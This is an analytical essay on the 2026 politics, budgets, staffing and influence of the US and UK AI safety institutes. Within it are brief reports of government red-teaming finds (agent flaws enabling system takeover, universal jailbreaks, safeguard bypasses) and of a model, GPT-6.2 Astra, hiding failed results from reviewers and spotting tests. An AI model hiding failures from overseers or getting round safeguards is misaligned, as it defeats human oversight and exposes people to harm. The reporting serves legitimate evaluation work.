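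The Treasury was a surprising choice to help lead a programme of technical tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial system, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. Several people who had shaped AI policy were also leaving. David Sacks, the president's main AI adviser, had moved to an outside advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to go.

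The order doesn't mention the US institute. The lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and BGR noted that the May draft left the secretary out of that consultation.

There was a good case for involving the NSA. Its staff break into computer systems, so they know what a real attack requires better than people who mainly run benchmarks. Secrecy also has some value, since criminals can use a public report that a new model is exceptionally good at one kind of attack. But the institute could already test models in classified settings and had agreements with five developers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, some officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

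Outside researchers also can't repeat classified benchmarks or find mistakes in them, and NIST's reputation depends on methods that others can check. The NSA has an additional conflict of interest, because it collects intelligence by exploiting software flaws and may sometimes prefer that nobody fixes them.

The order covered only hacking, so it did not affect the institute's work on chemical and biological risks, and it removed none of the institute's existing duties. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work and how it would be funded, so the NSA may have ended up relying on the institute's testers. In October, Reuters still described the institute as having a role in the government's framework for testing models before release.

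Accounts of the US institute's standing that summer conflict. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had placed more importance on the institute's work judging which models were a real jump in ability. The same month, NDTV described the institute as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions, citing Gold Eagle, a new White House programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. Both could be right if officials valued the institute's measurements but did not want its leaders involved in policy.

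### The reported halt to publication

One week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo, the pause would last while the government implemented the order, and the institute could continue testing models and sharing results with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction.

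The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to growing concern that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern might justify withholding the details of a dangerous test, but it is a weaker reason for withholding every report, since the institute could have published a general result without the details, as the UK institute often does.

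It is unclear how much the instruction stopped. The institute kept publishing reports on Chinese models, so either the pause was short or officials made exceptions. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The first claim, taken literally, was wrong. The Associated Press may have meant full reports on American models, but the institute had stopped publishing those long before the instruction.

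The instruction probably had the most effect on reports that the institute had not yet published, which outsiders cannot count. It may also have made staff more cautious about proposing new reports. An evaluation showing that a popular American model can help someone attack a bank could cause the White House many more problems than an evaluation of a Chinese model that trails its American competitors.

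### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and the head of the NSA, among others.

Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the institute had earned the trust of leading AI companies. He also praised it for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which he said helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. This was a shrewd argument to make to the Trump administration, which had told the institute to study Chinese models. Budd didn't mention the loss of human control over AI or ask for more reports on American models.

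He did not oppose the NSA's new role either. He called its expertise critical and wanted the two organisations to work together. He mainly asked officials to let the institute continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's text more naturally means that the director decides which models are "covered", while the agencies running the process share their assessments "as appropriate". If so, the order did not give the NSA a veto over publication, and the halt came from a separate decision by officials.

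### The third name

The institute's next name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traced Trump's complaints about the word to July 2025, when he launched his AI Action Plan. Trump proposed "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his followers on several alternatives in September 2026, and settled on "super intelligence" three days later in a speech to the United Nations.

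The order he signed a week later directed the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old term in official settings. NIST complied quickly. Its topic page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, uses the new term and has a modification date of 30 September.

The institute got its third name as part of this government-wide change, so unlike the 2025 renaming, this one wasn't a judgement about what the institute should do. But it created a problem for NIST, which depends on precise terms. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which may not exist yet, and NIST now has to use nearly the same word for any ordinary chatbot.

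Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force in the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no legal authority. One of its four leaders was Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of coordinating AI work across the government. The institute now had another group of senior officials above it with an interest in its findings.

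### Supervision by the White House

On 12 October, Reuters passed on a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The report didn't name the three officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

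A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the institute jointly with him. That would have been around April, the month Burns lost the job. Lutnick may have made the offer to repair relations after that appointment or to prevent another surprise, though nobody has reported a connection.

If the Commerce official was right about the invitation, Cairncross was already helping to run the institute, with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's agreement, when he reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. He would then not have been simply an outsider interfering in another department's work. But Lutnick would have given up part of his control before the executive order, and before most people outside the government knew there was a dispute.

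In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials with knowledge of the discussions said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. This may be the same plan that The Information described, or a compromise that left people in their old jobs. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the three officials moved. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute and instead talked about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

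Officially, the institute still belongs to NIST, and Raman still runs it. An informal arrangement makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. If a report doesn't appear, a member of Congress can ask Raman why, but the person who stopped it may work elsewhere and have no official role. The UK government also moved its institute closer to the centre of government in 2026, but it publicly announced the transfer to the Cabinet Office, so Parliament knows which minister to question.

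### Political interference or more influence?

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or weaken the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could serve the public.

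Officials could interfere by changing a result, keeping it secret or deciding what the institute tests. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. The reported halt is reasonable evidence that officials have withheld results, and since 2025 the administration has openly directed the institute towards Chinese models. The evidence therefore supports critics' complaints about missing reports better than their suggestions that the published ones are false.

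Others told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could help the institute. Being closer to the president could make it more prominent and might bring it more money, which it needed with a budget of only $10 million a year. They have a point. An office two levels below a cabinet secretary has little chance of persuading the NSA or the Treasury to cooperate, and the institute had just lost part of its subject area to both. If the White House relied on the institute's tests, those agencies would have more reason to listen.

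So far there is better evidence that the White House is supervising the institute than that it is supporting it. No report describes a larger budget, and the institute still had no permanent director in November, seven months after its management reportedly became a White House concern. In September, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety agreement, but his administration has not said who will check whether they comply. The institute was the obvious candidate, and giving it that task would have been an easy way for the White House to show that it valued the institute.

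Closer political control could also make companies less willing to cooperate. SAN reported that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. There is no evidence that the institute's tests led to this order. But a developer that voluntarily gives the department an unreleased model now has to consider whether the test results could help the same department restrict the developer's sales. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how such actions affect companies' compliance.

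OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the institute in early June, a week before the reported halt, and companies have not called for a weaker one. A company that must deal with the government anyway may prefer a technical office with predictable rules to a changing group of White House advisers.

### Proposals to put the institute in law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make the institute a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. A law could stop a future commerce secretary from closing the institute by announcement alone, and would give NIST a stronger claim to staff whom the White House wanted to move.

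Other proposals focus more on testing than on who does it. The Congressional Research Service mentioned two in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out security tests and transparency rules for frontier models. Such laws could give the institute a lot of work, or they could assign the work to another agency and leave the institute with less to do.

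Making the institute permanent would not alone have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The White House could still have rejected Burns, and officials could still have delayed reports. To protect publication, Congress would have to require the institute to release its findings by a deadline, with an exception for dangerous details that a named official would be responsible for applying.

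## Can the institutes pay for and keep the people they hire?

The UK institute has about nine times as much money as the US institute, but neither can pay close to what AI companies do. Both rely on people willing to take a large pay cut for a few years, and several of their best-known staff came from or later joined companies whose models the institutes test.

### Budgets

The US institute gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute gives its own budget as £66 million per financial year, which is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US institute therefore gets about one-ninth as much (the AP put it at one-eighth). Its budget is no higher than its initial funding in March 2024, before it had signed an agreement with any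 developer.

The UK widened the gap on 24 October 2026, when the government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret because the Treasury did not say how many years it covers. If the institute gets all of it in one year, its budget will nearly triple. Spread over four years, the money would increase the annual budget by about 45%. Either way, it is a large addition to the government's total backing for the institute, which The New York Times had put at £360 million in May.

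### What the UK institute pays

*Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute's advert for jobs attacking models' safeguards, lists the institute's full pay scale for researchers. The advert closed on 30 September 2026. The last column below applies the advertised pension rate of 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
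| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | About £21,600 |

The institute uses the allowance to pay more than the civil service normally would for technical work. Staff receive it as part of their salary, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. At level 7 it makes up almost half of the salary. If the institute based its pension contribution on the whole salary, it would pay in about £42,000 a year for a level 7 researcher instead of £21,600.

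Total salaries have not risen for at least two years. The AI Safety Institute offered the same £105,000 to £135,000 for levels 5 and 6 in a 2024 advert, and the 2025 job advert *Research Scientist* has the same totals at every level. Base salary for level 5 staff has risen by £6,910 from the £54,710 in the 2024 advert, but the allowance at the bottom of level 5 has fallen by the same amount. Rises in civil service pay have therefore increased these researchers' pensions without increasing the salaries on offer.

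The £145,000 ceiling, which applies to everyone except senior leaders, probably has more to do with fairness inside the civil service, where many senior officials earn less than that, than with a shortage of money. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate would cost about £16.7 million a year in salaries and pension contributions, before payroll taxes, or a quarter of the institute's budget. The extra £120 million could therefore pay for many more researchers without helping the institute compete for any particular one.

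The US institute has a much tighter budget. At the same cost per person, its $10 million would pay for about 45 people and leave nothing for computing power.

### US federal pay and a worked example

US law caps most federal salaries at the rate for Level IV of the Executive Schedule, a pay scale for senior appointees. That rate was $195,200 in 2025. NIST has its own pay system, which gives managers more freedom over starting salaries, but the same cap normally applies. Agencies can pay somewhat more in a few senior scientific posts. They can also offer term appointments, usually of one to four years. These suit researchers who want to try government without making a career of it, but they don't raise the cap.

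Suppose a senior researcher could work for either institute or for an AI company. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many people at the UK institute had turned down "multimillion-dollar pay packages", but it did not give the amounts or the period they covered. "Multimillion-dollar" means at least $2 million. Companies often pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, so the table shows $2 million both as one year's pay and spread over four years.

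| Employer | Pay per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, level 7 | About $195,000 (£145,000) | Advertised in 2026 |
| US institute, at the usual federal limit | $195,200 | 2025 limit |
| AI company, $2 million over four years | $500,000 | Illustration |
| AI company, $2 million a year | $2,000,000 | Illustration |

A researcher who spends two years at either institute would give up about $610,000 before tax on the lower company figure and $3.6 million on the higher one. The UK pension would offset less than $60,000 of that. Shares could make the real loss much larger, as Ian Hogarth's experience with Anthropic shows, or smaller if the company does badly.

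The top salaries at the two institutes are almost identical, but the US institute can afford far fewer people and has recently offered them less security. Job security usually makes up for some of the lower pay in government, but NIST's staff could not count on it in early 2025. Lawfare argued at the time that losing researchers could hurt the Trump administration's own plans for AI, because these researchers can help the government decide when and how to invest.

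### How long do people stay?

The UK institute has never expected all its researchers to make a career there. In its 2024 advert, it offered a temporary contract, loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. In an undated advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, it asks for people who can stay for at least 24 months. Some staff described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty". Someone who leaves after two years may therefore have stayed as long as the institute asked.

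There seems to be no public dataset of how many researchers have joined and left either institute, so outsiders can't calculate their turnover rates. The UK institute's growth from about 30 technical staff to more than 100 shows only that it has hired people faster than it has lost them. It would have grown by the same amount if it had hired 70 people and lost none or hired 140 and lost 70, but in the second case it would have lost much more experience.

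Vacancies are also weak evidence of whether the institutes can keep their staff. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings, four of which were general invitations to express interest, including one for a research director. Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal had both left by November, but the institute might have wanted another research director even if they had stayed.

The departures that reach the press are mostly those of leaders and founders, who are a poor guide to what research engineers do.

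| Person | Role | Came from | Next known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-creator of the UK institute | PhD research | Left the civil service in August 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | UK director | Downing Street | Interim director general for AI at DSIT |
| Jade Leung | UK chief technology officer | OpenAI | Vice-chair of the UK institute |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the UK taskforce's advisory board | Entrepreneur First | Anthropic, after other government roles |
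| Elizabeth Kelly | US director | White House | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | US head of AI safety | ARC | ARC; board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Chris Fall | US director | Government science posts | Center for Strategic and International Studies |

Rajkumar left when the institute was less than a year old (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Ilott left for a promotion within the department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced Ilott in autumn 2025. Beaumont was still interim director in May 2026. The UK institute has therefore also had a problem with temporary leadership, though a much milder one than the US institute, which lost two directors in four months.

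Transformer also reported that the two countries had agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. This could help the US institute in particular, since an employee on loan often stays on the home organisation's payroll. But a British tester would still need permission to see classified American work, so an exchange would be most useful for developing methods and testing models already on sale.

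### From the institutes to the companies

Kelly's move is the clearest case of a leader joining a company whose models her institute tested. As director, she oversaw the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

There is no evidence that Kelly had a job at Anthropic in mind when the institute negotiated with the company, and the institute reached an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, in the same month. She also left just after a change of president, when a Biden appointee would have needed a new job anyway. But a public official who may want to work for a company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody mentions a job. This problem is common in government, but it is worse at the institutes because only a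 handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist who leaves and wants to keep working with those models has few employers to choose from.

Such moves can also do some good. A former government tester may persuade a developer to take the institute's findings seriously, and Leung and Irving had worked at AI companies, so they could presumably advise the UK institute on how those companies make decisions. But a tester who joins a developer takes knowledge of how the institute's tests work, which the UK institute keeps confidential. Even after promising not to disclose documents, the tester would still know which weaknesses the institute usually looks for.

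### Rules on conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a company's models often have personal ties to it. They may own its shares, hope to work there again, or have to judge the work of friends. Keeping them away from only that company's models may not be enough, as Paul Christiano's wider recusal shows.

US rules are stricter than the UK's on paper. Federal criminal law bars employees from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of an organisation with which they are negotiating about a job. The exemption for small holdings in publicly traded companies doesn't cover shares in a private start-up. An employee who has to sell shares can often defer the capital gains tax. Ethics regulations also normally keep new staff off matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides it needs their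 help enough to make an exception.

Former federal employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part. Senior officials also face a temporary ban on lobbying their old department. These rules restrict what people do in a new job more than which job they take. A former tester can join a developer and work on its safety evaluations, as long as someone else deals with the government on the matters these rules cover.

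The UK relies more on disclosure and departments' judgement. Civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work and follow their department's instructions for managing them. After they leave, some need permission to take a related job. This requirement normally lasts up to one year, or two for the most senior. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby the government. These rules don't carry the criminal penalties that the US ones do.

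As a public appointee, Hogarth came under a different code of conduct from career officials. The code requires appointees to declare their own interests and those of close family members, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained when it published his. His agreement with the department on his investments is a reasonable model for any researcher who arrives with shares in an AI company. But it applied only to him, and the public knows much less about how the institute manages the interests of its ordinary staff. Staff on secondment are a particular concern because they still have jobs at other organisations to return to.

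Parliament's sharpest recent criticism concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds ambitious scientific projects. Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, was chairing ARIA when he accepted his job at Anthropic, and he intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how ARIA would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. She requested a reply by 18 September.

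Clifford could stay out of ARIA's decisions affecting Anthropic, but that would work only if such decisions were rare. ARIA doesn't test Anthropic's models, but Onwurah wrote that much of ARIA's research involves AI, and a chair who withdrew from all of it would miss a large part of the job. Recusal is also a poor solution for an institute leader with a connection to one of the few companies the institute exists to examine, though it works well for someone with a connection to one small supplier.

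### Company contributions to government work

AI companies also support government work directly. The October announcement of £120 million for the UK institute also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the lab's £300 million.

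EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that these contributions are resources and services, not cash. A company can value credits at the price it charges customers, though they may cost it much less to provide. The lab can't use OpenAI's credits to hire a biologist or buy a competitor's model. If its scientists build their work around the donated models, the government may later have to pay full price to keep using them.

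HM Treasury presented the support as "a vote of confidence" in the UK. The lab has a good answer to the charge that companies are buying favourable treatment, because it will be an independent nonprofit that works to prevent outbreaks and won't decide whether its donors' models are safe. But the Cabinet Office, which announced the donations, is also the UK institute's parent department. A minister who has just accepted up to £200 million in help from two companies could find it awkward when the institute publishes something embarrassing about either of them.

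OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the UK institute's grant programme, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the programme's £27 million. The money goes to outside researchers and not to the people who test OpenAI's models, which reduces the conflict of interest, but the institute still has a reason to want OpenAI to contribute again.

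The new lab may also make it harder for the institute to keep its staff. The Cabinet Office wants the lab to attract leading technical talent from industry and universities, where the institute also recruits. As an independent nonprofit, the lab may be able to pay more than the civil service allows. A biology researcher at the institute could join it without leaving London or going to work for an AI company.

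## How much influence did the hires gain?

Researchers from the AI safety community had their greatest influence on what the UK institute studies. They also affected companies, which fixed some of the flaws that government testers found, but they seem to have had little effect on the law. Neither country has a national law that makes developers submit frontier models for testing before release. The safety researchers also held fewer of the top jobs than people might expect from the debate about them.

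Influence can mean holding a post, shaping research, changing what companies do or changing policy. These are easy to confuse, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another. For example, someone can hold a senior post without changing anything, and a prime minister may repeat an institute's warning in Parliament even if no law follows.

### Who held the senior posts?

An official announcement is enough to show that someone held a post. The table below covers 20 people, classified by their documented work before they joined. The UK column lists everyone known to have served as chair, director, chief technology officer or research director. The US column lists the leaders the Commerce Department chose, including Collin Burns, who served only days.

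| Background before joining | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety community | 2: Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung | 2: Collin Burns, Paul Christiano |
| Government | 3: Adam Beaumont, Henry de Zoete, Oliver Ilott | 5: Mara Quintero Campbell, Chris Fall, Elizabeth Kelly, Mark Latonero, Elham Tabassi |
| Universities | 2: Yarin Gal, Chris Summerfield | 3: Arvind Raman, Rob Reich, Adam Russell |
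| Technology industry | 2: Ian Hogarth, Pawan Mudigonda | 0 |
| Unclassified | 1: Nate Burnikell | 0 |

Only four of the 20 came from the safety community, two at each institute. Leung's classification is the least certain of the four, because she worked on the governance of advanced AI rather than technical safety. Hogarth had publicly warned about "God-like" AI, but he was a founder and investor. De Zoete, now a director of the UK institute, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI. Burnikell, the other director, is unclassified because the institute's page introducing their joint letter to the Prime Minister gives Burnikell's job title but no career history.

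A count like this gives Burns's few days the same weight as Leung's three years. It also leaves out everyone below the top, such as the people who run the UK institute's alignment and control teams. And it leaves out outside partners such as ARC Evals, whose staff influenced the early tests without holding government posts.

By December 2026, none of the four had a full-time senior job at either institute. Burns and Irving had left, Leung had given up her full-time roles, and Christiano had recused himself from all model evaluations. If influence depended on holding a post, the safety community would have very little left.

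### What did they change in the research?

Good evidence of influence would be work that began after someone arrived, resembled their earlier research, and was unlikely to have started otherwise. Irving's record at the UK institute fits this well. He had proposed debate years before he joined, and within about a year of his arrival the institute had a programme on safety cases and an alignment agenda that relied heavily on debate. The agenda included research on obfuscated arguments, which few civil servants would have thought to fund.

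The institute had adopted other ideas before the hires joined. Three months before Irving started, it was already advertising for a head of loss-of-control evaluations, using ARC Evals' language.

By contrast, the institute's work on bias faded soon after Rumman Chowdhury left. Her departure may not have caused this, but it left the subject without a senior advocate comparable to Irving.

Christiano's influence on the US institute is harder to trace because the institute has published few of its results and doesn't say which staff members shaped its methods. The most visible feature of its published work, the comparison of Chinese and American models, came from the AI Action Plan.

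### Did companies change their models?

The best evidence of influence would be a company acknowledging that a dated test led it to make a specific change. OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied examples in September 2025. OpenAI said the US institute had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The company said it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, instead of just blocking that one attack. There is no obvious reason to doubt these accounts, since they admit specific weaknesses, though both companies had an interest in appearing cooperative.

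Broader figures are harder to interpret. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, on the UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, noted that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. The institute's reports to developers probably contributed to the improvement, but companies also employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to stop misuse, so nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway.

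All of these changes were to safeguards and security. There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling or significantly delaying a release because of either institute's findings. A developer that took an extra week to fix a flaw would have little reason to announce it, so there may well have been short delays that outsiders didn't notice.

In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, however, a peer alleged that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. A bypass doesn't prove that a release was reckless, since the institute has found one in every system it has tested. Judging this release would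 require knowing how hard the bypasses were to find and whether Anthropic fixed them in time, and neither is public.

### Jade Leung's advice to the Prime Minister

Leung got closer to the centre of government than anyone else from the safety community. She was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, so she could explain to the Prime Minister what the tests she was responsible for meant. This was efficient, but it left the Prime Minister with an adviser who was poorly placed to judge whether the institute was doing a good job.

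Advisers usually exert influence in private, so measuring it would require a witness willing to say that a decision changed after the adviser spoke. The public evidence of Leung's influence is mostly what ministers wrote when she stepped back in September 2026, for what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office credited her with helping to shape the government's approach to advanced AI across the public sector, national security and economic growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, listed her achievements as building up the institute, securing an AI deal between the UK and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government tries to speed up data centre construction.

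Ministers tend to be generous on these occasions, so the tribute is weak evidence of how much Leung achieved, though it is better evidence of what she worked on. The Ukraine deal and the Growth Zones have little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe, and data centres supply the computing power that more capable models need. A safety researcher who becomes the Prime Minister's adviser has to work on the Prime Minister's priorities, and in 2025 and 2026 those included economic growth.

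Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She will still give strategic advice, but the government plans to appoint a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister. If that person comes from outside AI safety, the safety community will lose its most direct access to Downing Street.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

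On 29 November, two months after Leung stepped back, the UK institute's directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which Downing Street published the next day. It was the institute's most visible intervention in policy. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they remained highly uncertain.

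Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported the company figures they cited. Anthropic said AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

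The directors also drew on the institute's own tests. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had once doubled every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. Tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and more than five times as long if it doubles every five.

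In another test, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, according to Faisal. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). This matters for oversight because companies hope to use AI models to monitor other AI models. In 85% of runs, Astra suspected that it was being tested.

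The directors wrote to the Prime Minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The alignment team had reached much the same view by May 2025, but had expressed it on a specialist forum.

The passages that Burnham read to Parliament and that the press quoted describe a danger but include no request for a particular law, power or budget. This fits the institute's usual caution, since it had written a month earlier that it was not trying to make its standards mandatory.

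### What followed the letter

On 30 November Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other committees, that humans had to remain in control of AI. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript. Burnham read out two passages from the letter and proposed four principles:

- People must be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
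- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while the UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and other countries would be able to use its expertise. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, but he didn't announce a law to compel transparency or evaluations.

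The letter is unlikely to have caused all this, because it reached Burnham on a Sunday and he could hardly have designed a Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 by Monday afternoon. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and he told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, pointed out that its report two weeks earlier had contained many of the same principles. The week before, services had been forced offline by a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government suspected AI had assisted.

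The letter looks more like published support for a decision Burnham had already made. But the institute had presumably been giving ministers similar advice in private for some time, and Burnham named it as one of the origins of his intervention, along with AI companies and other leaders. The institute also gave him a technical judgement from people who don't sell AI, which the companies couldn't do.

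This is also the best evidence that the safety community's ideas have spread beyond its members. In February 2025 Peter Kyle raised loss of control only in passing, in a speech that also dismissed "doomsayers". In November 2026 a prime minister made it the centre of his AI policy, on the advice of a former political adviser and a co-director whose background is unclear. AI's progress in between must be part of the explanation. The institute's researchers had spent that time working out how to measure the danger, so officials had results to point to when ministers began to worry.

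### Has any of this become law?

The clearest sign of influence on law would be a statute, or at least a bill, that its authors attributed to an institute's work. The UK has no such law, and for a long time ministers gave almost the same answer whenever anyone proposed one. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", so a medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals. In April 2026 Narayan made the same point in a written answer to a question about compulsory safety assessments, and described the institute's role as building an evidence base.

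According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in January 2026 that the government took the institute's research "very seriously", then repeated its line that AI should be regulated at the point of use. That approach is reasonable for AI used in a hospital or a bank, but much less useful for a model that could escape its developer's control before anyone uses it.

The pressure grew in the autumn. At a September event in Parliament, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the institute (Figueiredo 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). In October, in an article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was "still fit for purpose". Taylor credited it with keeping the UK in touch with AI development in the US and China, but described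 it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

The institute was created to find out what models can do and tell the government, and it does this well, as Burnham's use of its letter shows. Its job does not include stopping a dangerous release. People who think someone should have that job are criticising Parliament and ministers more than the institute, although a legal basis could help it with both tasks.

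Narayan's position has shifted slightly. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, he told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if that became the best way to keep the public safe. He warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism".

American legislators have got further, though only with proposed laws. In June a House committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the US institute in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By December Congress had three stronger proposals before it. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

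Government testing in 2024 and 2025 probably made such bills easier to imagine, because legislators could see that testing was feasible. But there is no evidence that the safety researchers at the US institute inspired the bills. A new regulator might also take over the institute's work. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. That instruction came from the Super Intelligence Force, not the institute.

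### Did the hires distract government from present harms?

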